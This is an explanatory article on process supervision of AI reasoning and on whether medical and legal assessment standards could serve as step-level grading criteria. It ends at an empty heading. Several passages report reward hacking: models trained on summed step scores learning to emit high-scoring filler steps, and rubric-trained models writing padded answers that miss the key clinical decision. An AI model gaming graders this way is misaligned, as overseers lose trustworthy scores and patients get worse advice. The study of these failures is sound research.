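# Professional reasoning standards in law, medicine and engineering as criteria for checking AI reasoning step by step

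## What does it mean to oversee an AI's reasoning step by step?

Law, medicine and engineering each have written standards for judging whether a practitioner reasoned well, regardless of whether the result was good. A law examiner can give high marks to an answer whose conclusion other lawyers would dispute if the candidate found the right rule and applied it properly to the facts. A hospital that reviews a death can conclude that the doctor's reasoning was sound. Developers of AI systems could use similar standards to judge the reasoning that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, often writes out before answering a hard question. Checking the reasoning is useful because in many fields nobody can check the answer itself, or not in time to matter.

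Researchers call the text of those intermediate steps a reasoning trace. An overseer can judge or train the model by its final answer only, which is called outcome supervision, or by the individual steps, which is called process supervision. For process supervision, the overseer, whether a person or another AI system, needs a step-level criterion, which is a rule for deciding whether a step is acceptable regardless of the final answer. Such a rule is easy to state for arithmetic but harder to state for a diagnosis or a legal opinion, where the professions' own standards might serve as the criterion.

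### How step marking began in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind made the first thorough comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained language models on grade-school word problems and measured two kinds of mistake. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems on which the model gets the wrong number. The trace error rate is the share of correctly answered problems in which human annotators found at least one bad step. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model reached the correct answer, 12, through a step stating that "there are 2 days in a day".

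Models trained only on final answers and models trained to imitate human worked solutions got similar shares of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. But among right answers, 19.8% of those from the answer-trained models contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% for the models that imitated worked solutions. Uesato and colleagues concluded that, as a rule of thumb, outcome feedback suits tasks that have a reliable and complete measure of success, and process feedback suits the rest.

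Six months later OpenAI made the comparison on harder problems and with far more labels. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people read mathematical solutions line by line and mark each step positive, negative or neutral. For most of the project, the labellers stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. They used it to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a trace, and used the scores to pick one solution out of 1,860 attempts at each test problem. The chosen solution was right 78.2% of the time. On recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, picking among 100 attempts by step scores gave 72.9% correct, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers. The two reward models were trained on different data, and the gap may partly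 reflect that, but process supervision also did better in a smaller experiment where only the form of supervision differed.

Most of these problems had answers that were easy to check. Lightman and colleagues expected that to stop being true in more complex domains.

### From step scores to a score for the whole trace

An outcome reward model takes a question $q$ and a complete response $x$ and estimates the probability that the final answer is right. A process reward model takes one step at a time. In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the step score is

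$$p_t = \mathrm{PRM}([q, x_{1:t-1}],\, x_t)$$

where $x_t$ is step number $t$, $x_{1:t-1}$ stands for all the steps before it, and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the step is correct. A trace of $n$ steps therefore has $n$ scores, and anyone who wants to compare two traces has to reduce each set to a single number. A common rule is that a trace is worth its weakest step:

$$\text{trace score} = \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

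Suppose a process reward model scores two traces of three steps each.

| | Step scores | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace A | 0.95, 0.95, 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.361 |
| Trace B | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.343 |

Trace A has the higher mean because its two strong steps offset a weak one, but trace B has the higher minimum. If the step that scored 0.40 rules out a heart attack, a supervising doctor would probably prefer trace B. The product of the scores, treated as the chance that every step is correct, is slightly higher for trace A. The product also penalizes longer traces, since each additional score below 1 lowers it.

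The rule for combining step scores made little difference when choosing among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. The rule can matter much more in training. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) used step scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. When they added the scores up, training collapsed near the start, because the preliminary "thinking" steps scored well and the model learned to produce those without solving the problem. When they used the minimum, which extra high-scoring steps can't raise, the model did about as well as one trained on checked answers, and in fewer training steps.

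### Where process reward models stand in 2026

The record since 2023 is mixed. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in developing its reasoning model R1, but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists DeepSeek's reasons: a step in general reasoning is hard to define, its correctness is hard to judge, and a learned step score leads to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task well.

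Getting reliable labels for each step is another difficulty. Human labels are the most dependable but are slow and expensive to collect, according to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025). Many developers therefore automate the labelling by having a model finish the solution many times from a given step and recording how often it reaches the right answer. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method is flawed because a model can reach a right answer from a wrong step.

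Their own method has a small model write out a check of every step, then rewards it only for correctly predicting whether the solution's final answer is right. On ProcessBench, which tests finding the first wrong step in a mathematical solution, the model scored 85.2 out of 100. OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 when simply asked to judge, and a process reward model trained on the human labels of PRM800K scored 56.5. On records of AI agents carrying out tasks over several turns, the same approach located the first error with only 49.1% accuracy.

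Fan and colleagues argue that in mathematics, knowing which steps are valid is nearly enough to know whether the answer is right, so a model that learns to predict outcomes has to learn to check steps. When steps and outcomes are only loosely connected, the model has less need to learn this. Medicine is surely such a case, since a patient can die after a sound diagnosis or recover after a careless one.

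Step scores can also reward fluency. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a solution that assumed four unknowns were equal and so reached the wrong maximum, but still received a process score of 0.736 because the argument was coherent. They got better results when they based the reward mainly on the checked answer and used step scores mainly to rank wrong attempts against one another. This method scored 74.9% on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 69.7% for training on answers alone, but it requires an answer that can be checked.

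### Why law and medicine are harder to check

A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution, or run code against tests. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that many other tasks have no such check, because they allow several good answers, whose quality may depend on context or on consequences that arrive much later. A patient with chest pain may recover whatever the doctor decides. A contract clause may never come before a court, and if it does, two judges may read it differently. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) add in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a good answer to an open medical question has to be accurate, complete, relevant and safe, so there is no single result to compare.

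Even when an answer can be checked, a correct answer does not always mean the reasoning was valid. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to very hard science questions and found that between 8.2% and 44.1% of the answers marked correct, depending on the model, came from invalid shortcuts, such as guessing a formula or trying numbers until one fitted.

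In place of an answer key, developers use a rubric: a written list of criteria, often weighted, against which someone marks a piece of work. The marker is usually a model judge, meaning a language model that marks another model's output against a rubric or a source. In the standard arrangement the judge gives each criterion a 1 or a 0, and the score is

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

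where $s_i$ is the verdict on criterion $i$ and $w_i$ its weight, negative for things the response should not do. Any total below 0 counts as 0. The largest effort of this kind in medicine is HealthBench, for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria by *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026)'s count. Criteria like these mostly apply to a finished response. They can grade the whole answer and leave its individual steps unmarked.

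Professional standards look like a ready source of criteria that go further. Practitioners wrote them for similar situations, where colleagues must assess a decision without an answer key, and the standards carry an authority that a developer's own checklist lacks. Some projects already draw on them. *FaithMed* (2026) turns the norms of evidence-based medicine into rewards for single steps. One criterion is whether the model cites retrieved evidence when it rules out an option. *BioPRM* (2026) mentions another such project, Med-PRM, which extends process reward models to medicine. In law, the expert rubrics of *PRBench* (2025) include one category for identifying and stating the applicable law correctly and another for applying it to the facts.

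According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), no single rubric or benchmark yet covers clinical reasoning as a whole, and the tools medical schools use to assess students have developed largely apart from the tests researchers use on AI.

### Five tests for a borrowed standard

A professional standard can supply step-level criteria for AI only if it passes five tests:

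1. It divides reasoning into steps.
2. It gives a verdict on each step.
3. Competent markers who apply it agree with one another.
4. The scores track good reasoning.
5. The scores still track good reasoning once a model trains on them.

A duty to take reasonable care can't by itself be used to check a single step, such as the sixth line of a reasoning trace, because it covers a practitioner's conduct as a whole. A checklist of the stages of a diagnosis does divide the reasoning into steps, but it can't be used to judge a step unless it also states what makes that step adequate. The physicians who wrote the criteria for *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) addressed both problems by breaking composite judgments into the smallest units that a marker could score, each describing one thing that a response should or should not do.

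Disagreement between raters can be larger than the error rate they are measuring. Uesato and colleagues had two people check each reasoning trace, and for one of their best models the average trace error rate was 3.8%. The rate was 0.5% when counting only errors that both raters flagged, and 7.1% when counting errors that either rater flagged.

Researchers report inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent markers agree, with two main statistics. Cohen's kappa suits verdicts such as "acceptable" and "not acceptable". It corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

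$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two lawyers mark the same 100 steps and each accepts 90, with both accepting 85 and both rejecting 5. They agree on 90% of the steps, but two markers who each accepted nine steps in ten at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.90. Of the 15 steps that at least one lawyer rejected, both rejected only 5.

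The intraclass correlation suits marks on a scale. It is the share of the variation in marks that comes from real differences between the pieces of work, rather than from differences between markers or from noise. If the same two lawyers give three whole traces marks out of ten, and the first gives 4, 6 and 8 while the second gives 6, 8 and 10, they rank the traces identically but the second is more generous. The variance between the traces' average marks is 4 and the variance between the lawyers' average marks is 2, so the intraclass correlation is 4 / (4 + 2), or 0.67. Another version ignores differences in generosity and would give 1, so a published figure means little without the name of the version used.

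Experts do not always agree closely when they score reasoning. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) cites a validation study of one clinical tool in which trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement on reasoning scores. Model judges also make errors. The automatic judge that Ren and colleagues built agreed with PhD-level experts on about 75% of solutions but caught only 61% of the shortcuts the experts had identified.

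Markers can also agree on a score that isn't valid, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, two markers could agree perfectly by counting words. Even a valid score for a written argument may not show whether the argument is faithful, that is, whether the stated reasoning reflects what produced the decision.

Training is the hardest of the five tests, because a model under training will find any gaps in the scoring. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical rubrics with a weak model as the judge. At intervals, three stronger judges reviewed the criteria that the weak judge had newly marked as met. All three rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% by the end. When a better judge did the scoring during training, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

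A better judge does not fix a bad scoring rule, though. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on clinical rubrics with the usual weighted sum raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, for whether the response gets the main decision right for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. A model judge produced both sets of scores, so they are not clinicians' verdicts, but the fall is hard to dismiss. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Like the mean in the example of the two traces, the weighted sum lets easy points make up for a missed decision. Grouping the criteria, so that a group counts only if all of them hold and no serious failure occurs, brought the second score up to 36.8, still far below the untrained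 model's 54.1.

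## How do doctors grade one another's reasoning?

When a patient enters hospital, the admitting doctor writes a note that ends with an assessment and plan, which says what the doctor thinks is wrong, why, and what to do about it. Senior doctors can mark that passage to see how well a trainee reasons. Medical schools also test reasoning with exams. In some, candidates read a short case and say how a new fact changes their view of it. In others, they examine an actor playing a patient while an examiner scores them. Medical educators have argued for years over whether any of these scores reflect good reasoning.

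### Marking an admission note

The IDEA tool is named for the four things an assessment should contain: an Interpretive summary of the case, a Differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain it), an Explanation of the most likely diagnosis, and an account of the Alternatives. In the original version, raters marked each part on a three-point scale, with no description of what the points meant. When physicians at a New York teaching hospital tried it on 15 notes, the intraclass correlation, a measure of their agreement, was only 0.55. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) describes how they revised it. Over three rounds and 90 notes, they discussed their disagreements and wrote an anchor, or description of what earns the mark, for each mark on the scale. The revised tool, Revised-IDEA, scores each note from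 0 to 10.

| Part of the note | What earns points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 1 point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical terms such as "volume overload" | 4 |
| Differential diagnosis | 1 point for a vague or implied list, such as "cardiac"; 2 for naming the possibilities and ranking them | 2 |
| Explanation of the leading diagnosis | 1 point for one objective finding; 2 for two or more | 2 |
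| Explanation of alternatives | 1 point for one objective finding about at least one alternative; 2 for two or more | 2 |

Suppose a trainee writes this assessment:

> A 68-year-old man, 12 days after a hip replacement, has had acute shortness of breath and pleuritic chest pain since this morning. Pulmonary embolism is most likely, given the recent surgery and his swollen left calf. Pneumonia is less likely because he has no fever. A heart attack is least likely, but we should rule it out.

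The trainee earns all 4 points for the summary, which gives a risk factor (the surgery), the complaint and the time course, and uses the precise term "pleuritic" for pain that worsens on breathing in. The trainee earns 2 points for naming and ranking three possibilities, and 2 more for supporting the leading one, a blood clot in the lungs, with two findings. The trainee earns only 1 point for the alternatives, because the answer gives one finding against pneumonia and none against a heart attack. The total is 9.

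The note would still score 9 if the patient's heart tracing had shown a heart attack and the trainee had overlooked it. Schaye and colleagues rated whether a note showed reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate. They couldn't check accuracy because they didn't have the patients' full records, but they expected a supervising doctor to judge both.

They applied the finished tool to 252 notes by 30 trainees. Three physicians each scored 50 of the notes, and the intraclass correlation was 0.84, which is high for a judgment of this kind. But all three belonged to the panel that developed the anchors, so raters new to the tool might agree less closely. The correlation also measures agreement on whole notes, not on any one part.

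To set a pass mark, four physicians each named the lowest and highest cut-off and failure rate they would accept. Combining their answers with the actual spread of scores gave a cut-off of 6, which 53% of the notes reached. The cut-off therefore depends partly on how many trainees the physicians were willing to fail. A note with a full summary and a ranked list of diagnoses already scores 6, so it counts as high-quality reasoning even if it gives no reason for any diagnosis. The average note scored 3.37 out of 4 on the summary but only 0.49 out of 2 on explaining alternatives.

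Another tool for the same purpose produced similar agreement between raters. *Documentation of Clinical Reasoning in Admission Notes of Hospitalists* (2019) describes a nine-item rubric, CRANAPL, which two raters applied to 285 notes by 120 qualified hospital doctors. The intraclass correlation was 0.83. Notes from two academic hospitals averaged 7.4 and 6.6 points, and notes from a community hospital averaged 5.2. The rubric measures how comprehensive the written reasoning is, so it can't show whether the doctors at the community hospital reasoned less well or simply wrote less down.

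### Scoring an answer against a panel of experts

The script concordance test, by contrast, samples candidates' judgments about new facts one at a time and requires no written explanation. It is based on the idea that experienced clinicians have organized networks of knowledge, called scripts, that link an illness to its usual signs and treatments. These clinicians judge how each new fact affects the possibilities they are considering.

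*Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a 63-year-old woman who arrives at an emergency department with weakness on her left side. The candidate is asked to suppose that they were thinking of a brain metastasis, a cancer that has spread to the brain, and then found that a CT scan without contrast dye was normal. They rate the effect of this finding on the hypothesis from −2 (ruled out or almost ruled out) through 0 (neither more nor less likely) to +2 (certain or almost certain). In another question about the same woman, the hypothesis is stroke and the new information is that she uses an oestrogen cream daily.

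No answer key exists for such questions, so the examiners make one from the answers of a panel of experienced doctors who take the test alone. If $n_a$ panellists choose answer $a$, a candidate who gives that answer receives

$$\text{credit}(a) = \frac{n_a}{\max_b n_b}$$

The denominator is the number of panellists who chose the commonest answer. Suppose 15 panellists consider the normal CT scan, and 9 choose −1, 5 choose −2 and 1 chooses 0. The credits are then:

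| Candidate's answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panellists who chose it | 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Credit | 5/9 = 0.56 | 9/9 = 1 | 1/9 = 0.11 | 0 | 0 |

The test score is the average credit over all the questions, as a percentage. Fournier, Demeester and Charlin (2008), in *Script Concordance Tests*, recommend a panel of 15 for important exams and say that having more than 20 members adds little. They also explain that the examiners want some disagreement, unlike writers of multiple-choice questions, who would throw out a question that divided the experts. Questions with moderate disagreement are better at telling experienced candidates from inexperienced ones in this test.

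Of the instruments doctors use, the script concordance test comes closest to a criterion for checking individual steps of reasoning. Each question isolates a single inference, from one fact to one hypothesis, and the credit given is a grade for that inference. Some evidence suggests that scores rise with experience. In *Construct validity of script concordance testing*, fourth-year medical students averaged 68.9%, compared with 64.0% for third-years. In another comparison, 13 general practitioners averaged 70.4% and 105 students 64.9%. However, scores for the two student years overlapped considerably, with a standard deviation of about 8 points within each year.

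### The advantage of cautious answers

The most serious criticism came from Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They argued that the scoring key is logically inconsistent. For example, if the panel splits, the formula can give credit to both "more likely" and "less likely", although the same fact can't make a hypothesis both more and less likely. They also objected that studies of the test's reliability had mostly reported coefficient alpha, a measure of how consistently the questions rank the candidates. Those studies had not measured how much the scores would change with a different panel, or if the same candidates sat the test again.

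They also found that candidates could raise their scores by avoiding the ends of the scale. *Improving the validity of Script Concordance Testing by optimising and balancing items* (Wan, Tor and Hudson, 2018) gives the figures from this reanalysis of a 40-question test. The candidates averaged 49.5%. Changing every −2 to −1 and every +2 to +1 would have raised their average to 69.2%. A candidate who answered 0 to every question, without reading the cases, would have scored 57.6%.

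Part of the reason is that panellists' answers tend to cluster, so the options next to the most common answer earn partial credit. An answer of −1 can earn credit when most of the panel chooses −2 or 0, but −2 is next to only one other option. Test writers had also chosen few questions on which the panel's most common answer was −2 or +2. On one 2012 exam paper that Wan and colleagues studied, the average credit was 0.51 for answering 0 and 0.13 for answering +2.

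Lubarsky and colleagues objected that the panel in Lineberry's data had only eight members, too few for a stable key. They repeated the exercise with three tests that had larger panels.

| Test | Panellists | Average candidate | Answering 0 throughout | Answering at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 42 | 59.3% | 52.2% | 35.8% |
| Neurology | 16 | 67.9% | 53.2% | 35.9% |
| General surgery | 21 | 68.1% | 51.7% | 42.6% |

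With the larger panels, answering 0 throughout no longer beat the average candidate, but it still did far better than guessing. In two of the three tests it would have passed with a pass mark two standard deviations below the average, and in radiation oncology it matched the average medical student's score of 51.6%. Lubarsky and colleagues found no sign that real candidates had used this strategy, but they accepted that it was a significant threat to the test's validity.

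Avoiding extreme answers is a less bold strategy than answering 0 to everything, and it helps weak candidates most. *The script concordance test for clinical reasoning* (See, Tan and Lim, 2014) found that on two tests for lung and critical care trainees, this strategy raised the scores of the ten lowest scorers by at least one standard deviation. The advantage disappeared when the panel's most common answer was an extreme on half the questions.

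Wan and colleagues had introduced that balance into real exams at an Australian medical school from 2013. Students' actual answers averaged 57.4%. Softening their extreme answers would have cut the average to 46.7%, and answering 0 throughout would have scored 23.9%. This is good evidence that careful test writing can close the loophole, at least for these two strategies.

Closing it also has a drawback. Lubarsky and colleagues tried removing the questions to which most panellists answered 0, and pointed out that these questions test whether a candidate can recognize an irrelevant fact. The Australian school also discards or rewrites 20–30% of its questions each year because the panel disagrees too much, which removes some of the uncertainty that the test is meant to sample. The formula has changed little in practice. *Evaluating clinical reasoning in first year DPT students*, a study of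 trainee physical therapists, uses the same panel-based credits and describes them as the most common method in the health professions.

Students who take the test once or twice may never notice that cautious answers score better, but a model rewarded with such scores over thousands of questions would probably learn to give them.

### Checklists and overall ratings

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move between stations and do a different task at each, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner at each station scores the candidate, either with a checklist of things to do or with an overall rating of how well the candidate did them. The checklist looks like the better model for step-by-step marking, since each item is marked separately.

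*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, residents (doctors in specialist training) and experienced family physicians at the psychiatry stations of a clinical exam. The experienced physicians got the best overall ratings but scored worse on the checklists than both the residents and the students.

One likely explanation is that experienced doctors ask fewer of the listed questions because they need fewer to reach a view. A follow-up study, *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002), classified every remark in videotaped interviews by 14 people from each of the three groups. Questions made up 76% of what the students said and 67% of what the experienced physicians said. The physicians spent more of the interview on remarks such as summaries, which a checklist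 of questions doesn't credit. The researchers looked for a pattern that would identify an expert, but only the use of summaries differed reliably between the groups. They concluded that the other patterns were too subtle to count, which would make a better checklist hard to write.

For years many medical educators took the 1999 result as settled. Wood and Pugh (2019) pointed out that it came mainly from two psychiatry stations, and tested it on 27 stations that internal medicine residents had taken over three exams. Overall ratings rose with years of training while checklist scores did not at only one station. Both rose equally at 13 stations. Ilgen and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in a 2015 systematic review of 45 studies that used both methods. Examiners agreed with one another about as closely on checklists (0.81) as on overall ratings (0.78), and the two kinds of score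 were mostly correlated. However, each task needed its own checklist.

These results weaken the general claim against checklists, but they don't directly contradict Hodges and colleagues, whose surprising 1999 result concerned physicians who had finished training long before. Wood and Pugh's candidates were all in their first four years after medical school. Checklists may measure progress well while doctors are still learning to be thorough, and fail once they have learned what they can safely leave out.

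Checklists have also changed. Homer, Fuller and Hallam (2020), in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*, describe a final-year exam in which a typical station has 13 items, instead of dozens of isolated actions to tick. Some items group several related actions into one judgment, and the important ones carry more points. To test the weights, Homer and colleagues rescored the exam with every item counting the same. The result changed for only eight candidates, or 3%, but by their estimate that was about 30% of the candidates close to the pass mark. They note that some schools also require candidates to pass a minimum number of stations, so that strong performances can't fully make up for failures elsewhere. Scoring a reasoning trace by its weakest step similarly limits how far strong steps can make up for a weak one.

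### Skill on one case says little about the next

In the 1970s the psychologist Arthur Elstein and colleagues set out to find the reasoning process that makes someone a good diagnostician. They watched physicians and students think aloud while interviewing actors. Schmidt and Mamede (2020) report in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* that both groups thought of a few possible diagnoses early on and then gathered information to test them. The physicians had better hypotheses but used the same method as the students.

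The research also showed that a doctor who solved one case well was not especially likely to solve the next. Elstein called this content specificity, and others call it case specificity. Later studies found the same even within a single specialty. This disappointed examiners, many of whom had hoped to measure a general skill of medical problem-solving. *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, a history of the dispute, quotes the assessment specialist Christine McGuire, who in 1985 called that hope a "chimera". Norman (2005) concluded that expertise comes from having knowledge available in many forms, including a store of problems already solved, and that practice on many examples may matter more than learning any particular strategy.

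The inconsistency known as "case specificity" arises more between questions on the same case than between cases. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed three Canadian licensing exams taken by 6,342 graduating medical students. Each exam had about 35 written cases, with questions on the key decisions in each. The variance from students doing unusually well or badly on particular cases was 0.0195. The variance from their doing so on particular questions within a case was 0.1106, though this figure also includes chance slips. About 80% of the measurement error came from differences between questions on the same case. For a fixed amount of exam time, two or three questions per case gave the most reliable scores, but reliability was still only about 0.58.

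A student who orders the right test may therefore still misread the result, or read it correctly and then choose the wrong treatment. If models behave the same way, an overseer who grades only the first steps of a trace can't assume the later ones are equally good, and a few well-reasoned cases won't show that a model reasons well across a specialty.

### Why experts write fewer steps

Experts often don't write down all their steps, so a grader can't mark every one. Schmidt and Boshuizen (1993), in *On the origin of intermediate effects in clinical case recall*, gave a 270-word case to 120 people: first-year students in allied health courses, medical students in their second, fourth and sixth years, and internists (specialists in adult medicine). The patient, a young drug user with a high fever, had a bacterial infection of a heart valve. The participants wrote down what they remembered,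 gave a diagnosis and explained the biology behind the patient's symptoms.

Diagnostic accuracy rose with training, but medical students wrote the longest explanations. The researchers measured length by counting propositions, which are small claims that link two concepts. One fourth-year student produced 42 and tried to account for almost every sign in the case. A randomly chosen internist with 11 years of experience produced 10 and mentioned neither bacteria nor blood poisoning. Some of the student's extra detail was unsound. The student traced the infection to a cat bite, while the researchers' scoring key gave a point for contaminated needles.

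Schmidt and Boshuizen call their explanation knowledge encapsulation. With practice, a doctor combines a chain of detailed links into a single concept and then reasons with that concept. "Septic condition", for example, stood for 26 propositions in the case text. Two other results support this account. When the researchers checked the explanations against 11 high-level propositions that together accounted for the whole case, the number of matches rose with expertise, even though experts wrote less. Cutting reading time from three and a half minutes to 30 seconds generally shortened the students' explanations but left the internists' almost unchanged, as one would expect if the internists had not been working through the details.

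*How expertise develops in medicine* (2007), a review of the research, reports that most studies agree with the theory, though researchers still dispute how much biological knowledge doctors use when they work on a case. *Case representation by medical experts, intermediates and novices for laboratory data* (Verkoeijen, Rikers and colleagues, 2004), a study of memory for laboratory results, found only partial support. The doctors in the 1993 experiment wrote their explanations after the diagnosis, so they may have left out things they considered.

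Even so, the finding is a problem for any marker who deducts points for missing steps. Suppose an experienced doctor admits the man from the earlier example and writes only: "Acute pulmonary embolism 12 days after hip replacement. CT and anticoagulation." This note earns at most 4 points on Revised-IDEA because it names no symptom, ranks no alternatives and gives only one piece of evidence for the diagnosis. The trainee's note earned 9 points, and would have earned the same score even if the diagnosis had been wrong.

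A short note isn't evidence of expertise either, since a doctor who never considered pneumonia would leave it out too. Whether the writer connects the facts may be a better sign than length. In *Problem formulation by medical students*, Auclair (2007) asked 32 third-year students to summarize a difficult case of heart-valve infection and then diagnose it. Twelve got it right. Accurate students tended to use higher-level concepts and state how they were related, while almost all of those who missed the diagnosis reported observations without connecting them. A marker who can't tell whether a doctor compressed a step or never took it can ask the doctor to supply it. Earlier work by Boshuizen and Schmidt suggests that experts can do so, because the detailed knowledge remains accessible to them.

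## How do AI models score on tests of clinical reasoning?

Researchers have given AI models several of the tests that medical educators use on doctors, and the models' scores depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering, earned full marks on Revised-IDEA for 78 of 80 written responses. It averaged 58.2% on script concordance questions, which was lower than the score of GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model without that reasoning step.

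### Full marks for written reasoning

In an early study, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians*, Cabral and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 with physicians on 20 simulated cases from NEJM Healer, a teaching programme from the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine. Each case had four stages: the complaint and vital signs, further questioning, the physical examination, and test results. *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024) reports that 21 attending physicians (senior doctors who have finished training) and 18 residents each worked through one case. At every stage they wrote out and justified a list of possible diagnoses. GPT-4 got the same instructions and did all 20 cases, in August 2023 according to HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024).

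The medians and error rates below come from MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*. The counts of perfect scores come from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), a follow-up that tested o1-preview on the same cases.

| | Responses | Median score | Perfect scores | Responses with incorrect reasoning |
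|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents | 72 | 8 | 16 | 2.8% |
| Attending physicians | 80 | 9 | 28 | 12.5% |
| GPT-4 | 80 | 10 | 47 | 13.8% |
| o1-preview | 80 | 10 | 78 | not reported |

Among the three groups with an error rate, those with higher scores made errors more often. GPT-4 made errors in 11 responses, attending physicians in 10 and residents in two, so the main difference is between the residents and the other two groups. Perhaps responses with more claims are more likely to contain an error.

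Cabral and colleagues counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high, while the tool's developers set the cut-off at 6. The estimated probability of a high score was 0.99 for GPT-4, 0.76 for attending physicians and 0.56 for residents. But a response can score 8 without giving any reason against the alternatives, and it can score 10 even if its reasons are wrong. If 99% of GPT-4's responses scored at least 8, then so did at least ten of its eleven responses with incorrect reasoning.

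The test left almost no room to improve on o1-preview, which earned perfect scores on 78 of its 80 responses. The two physicians who marked the responses agreed on the score for 79 of them. Brodeur and colleagues also measured what share of the "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous conditions a doctor should consider even when they are unlikely, each respondent listed from the first-stage information. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents. Each group had at most 18 responses, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, o1-preview's large lead in written reasoning did not bring a clear lead in listing the diagnoses that matter most for safety.

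Their widest gap came from a different rubric, which scored decisions about managing a patient. On five cases, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. The Substack writer allenlimd objects in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks* that this rubric mostly adds up points and rarely penalizes anything. One question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items, and a CT scan of the abdomen earns the same single point as asking whether the patient can afford food. A long answer therefore earns more points than a focused one. The physicians' scores also came from an earlier study with different graders. Together, these problems make the size of the gap hard to interpret, though neither shows that o1-preview managed the cases badly.

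### Real patients in an emergency department

Brodeur and colleagues also used the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital. The later model o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient, after the emergency doctor's evaluation, and on admission. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing the source of each one. The table gives the share of lists that contained the correct diagnosis or something very close to it.

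| | First assessment | After the emergency doctor | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The model's advantage was largest when there was least information, and it was significant only at the first two stages. An earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), reported 79 cases, with scores of 65.8%, 69.6% and 79.7% for o1. The published version, which dropped "superhuman" from the title, reports slightly higher percentages for the model and both physicians, so the comparison barely changed.

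This is the best-controlled experiment in the paper, since the doctors and the models saw the same records and the same people graded them. But we learn little about reasoning from it, because it tested only outcomes. To hide who wrote each answer, the researchers used software to reduce it to a ranked list of disease names with the abbreviations spelled out, which also removed any reasons given. The graders usually couldn't identify the source, with one answering "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%. Even on these lists, the two graders gave the same score only 54% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51.

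The task was also narrower than some headlines suggested. The model offered a second opinion on paper and made no decisions about live patients, as Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

### Where models fall short of senior doctors

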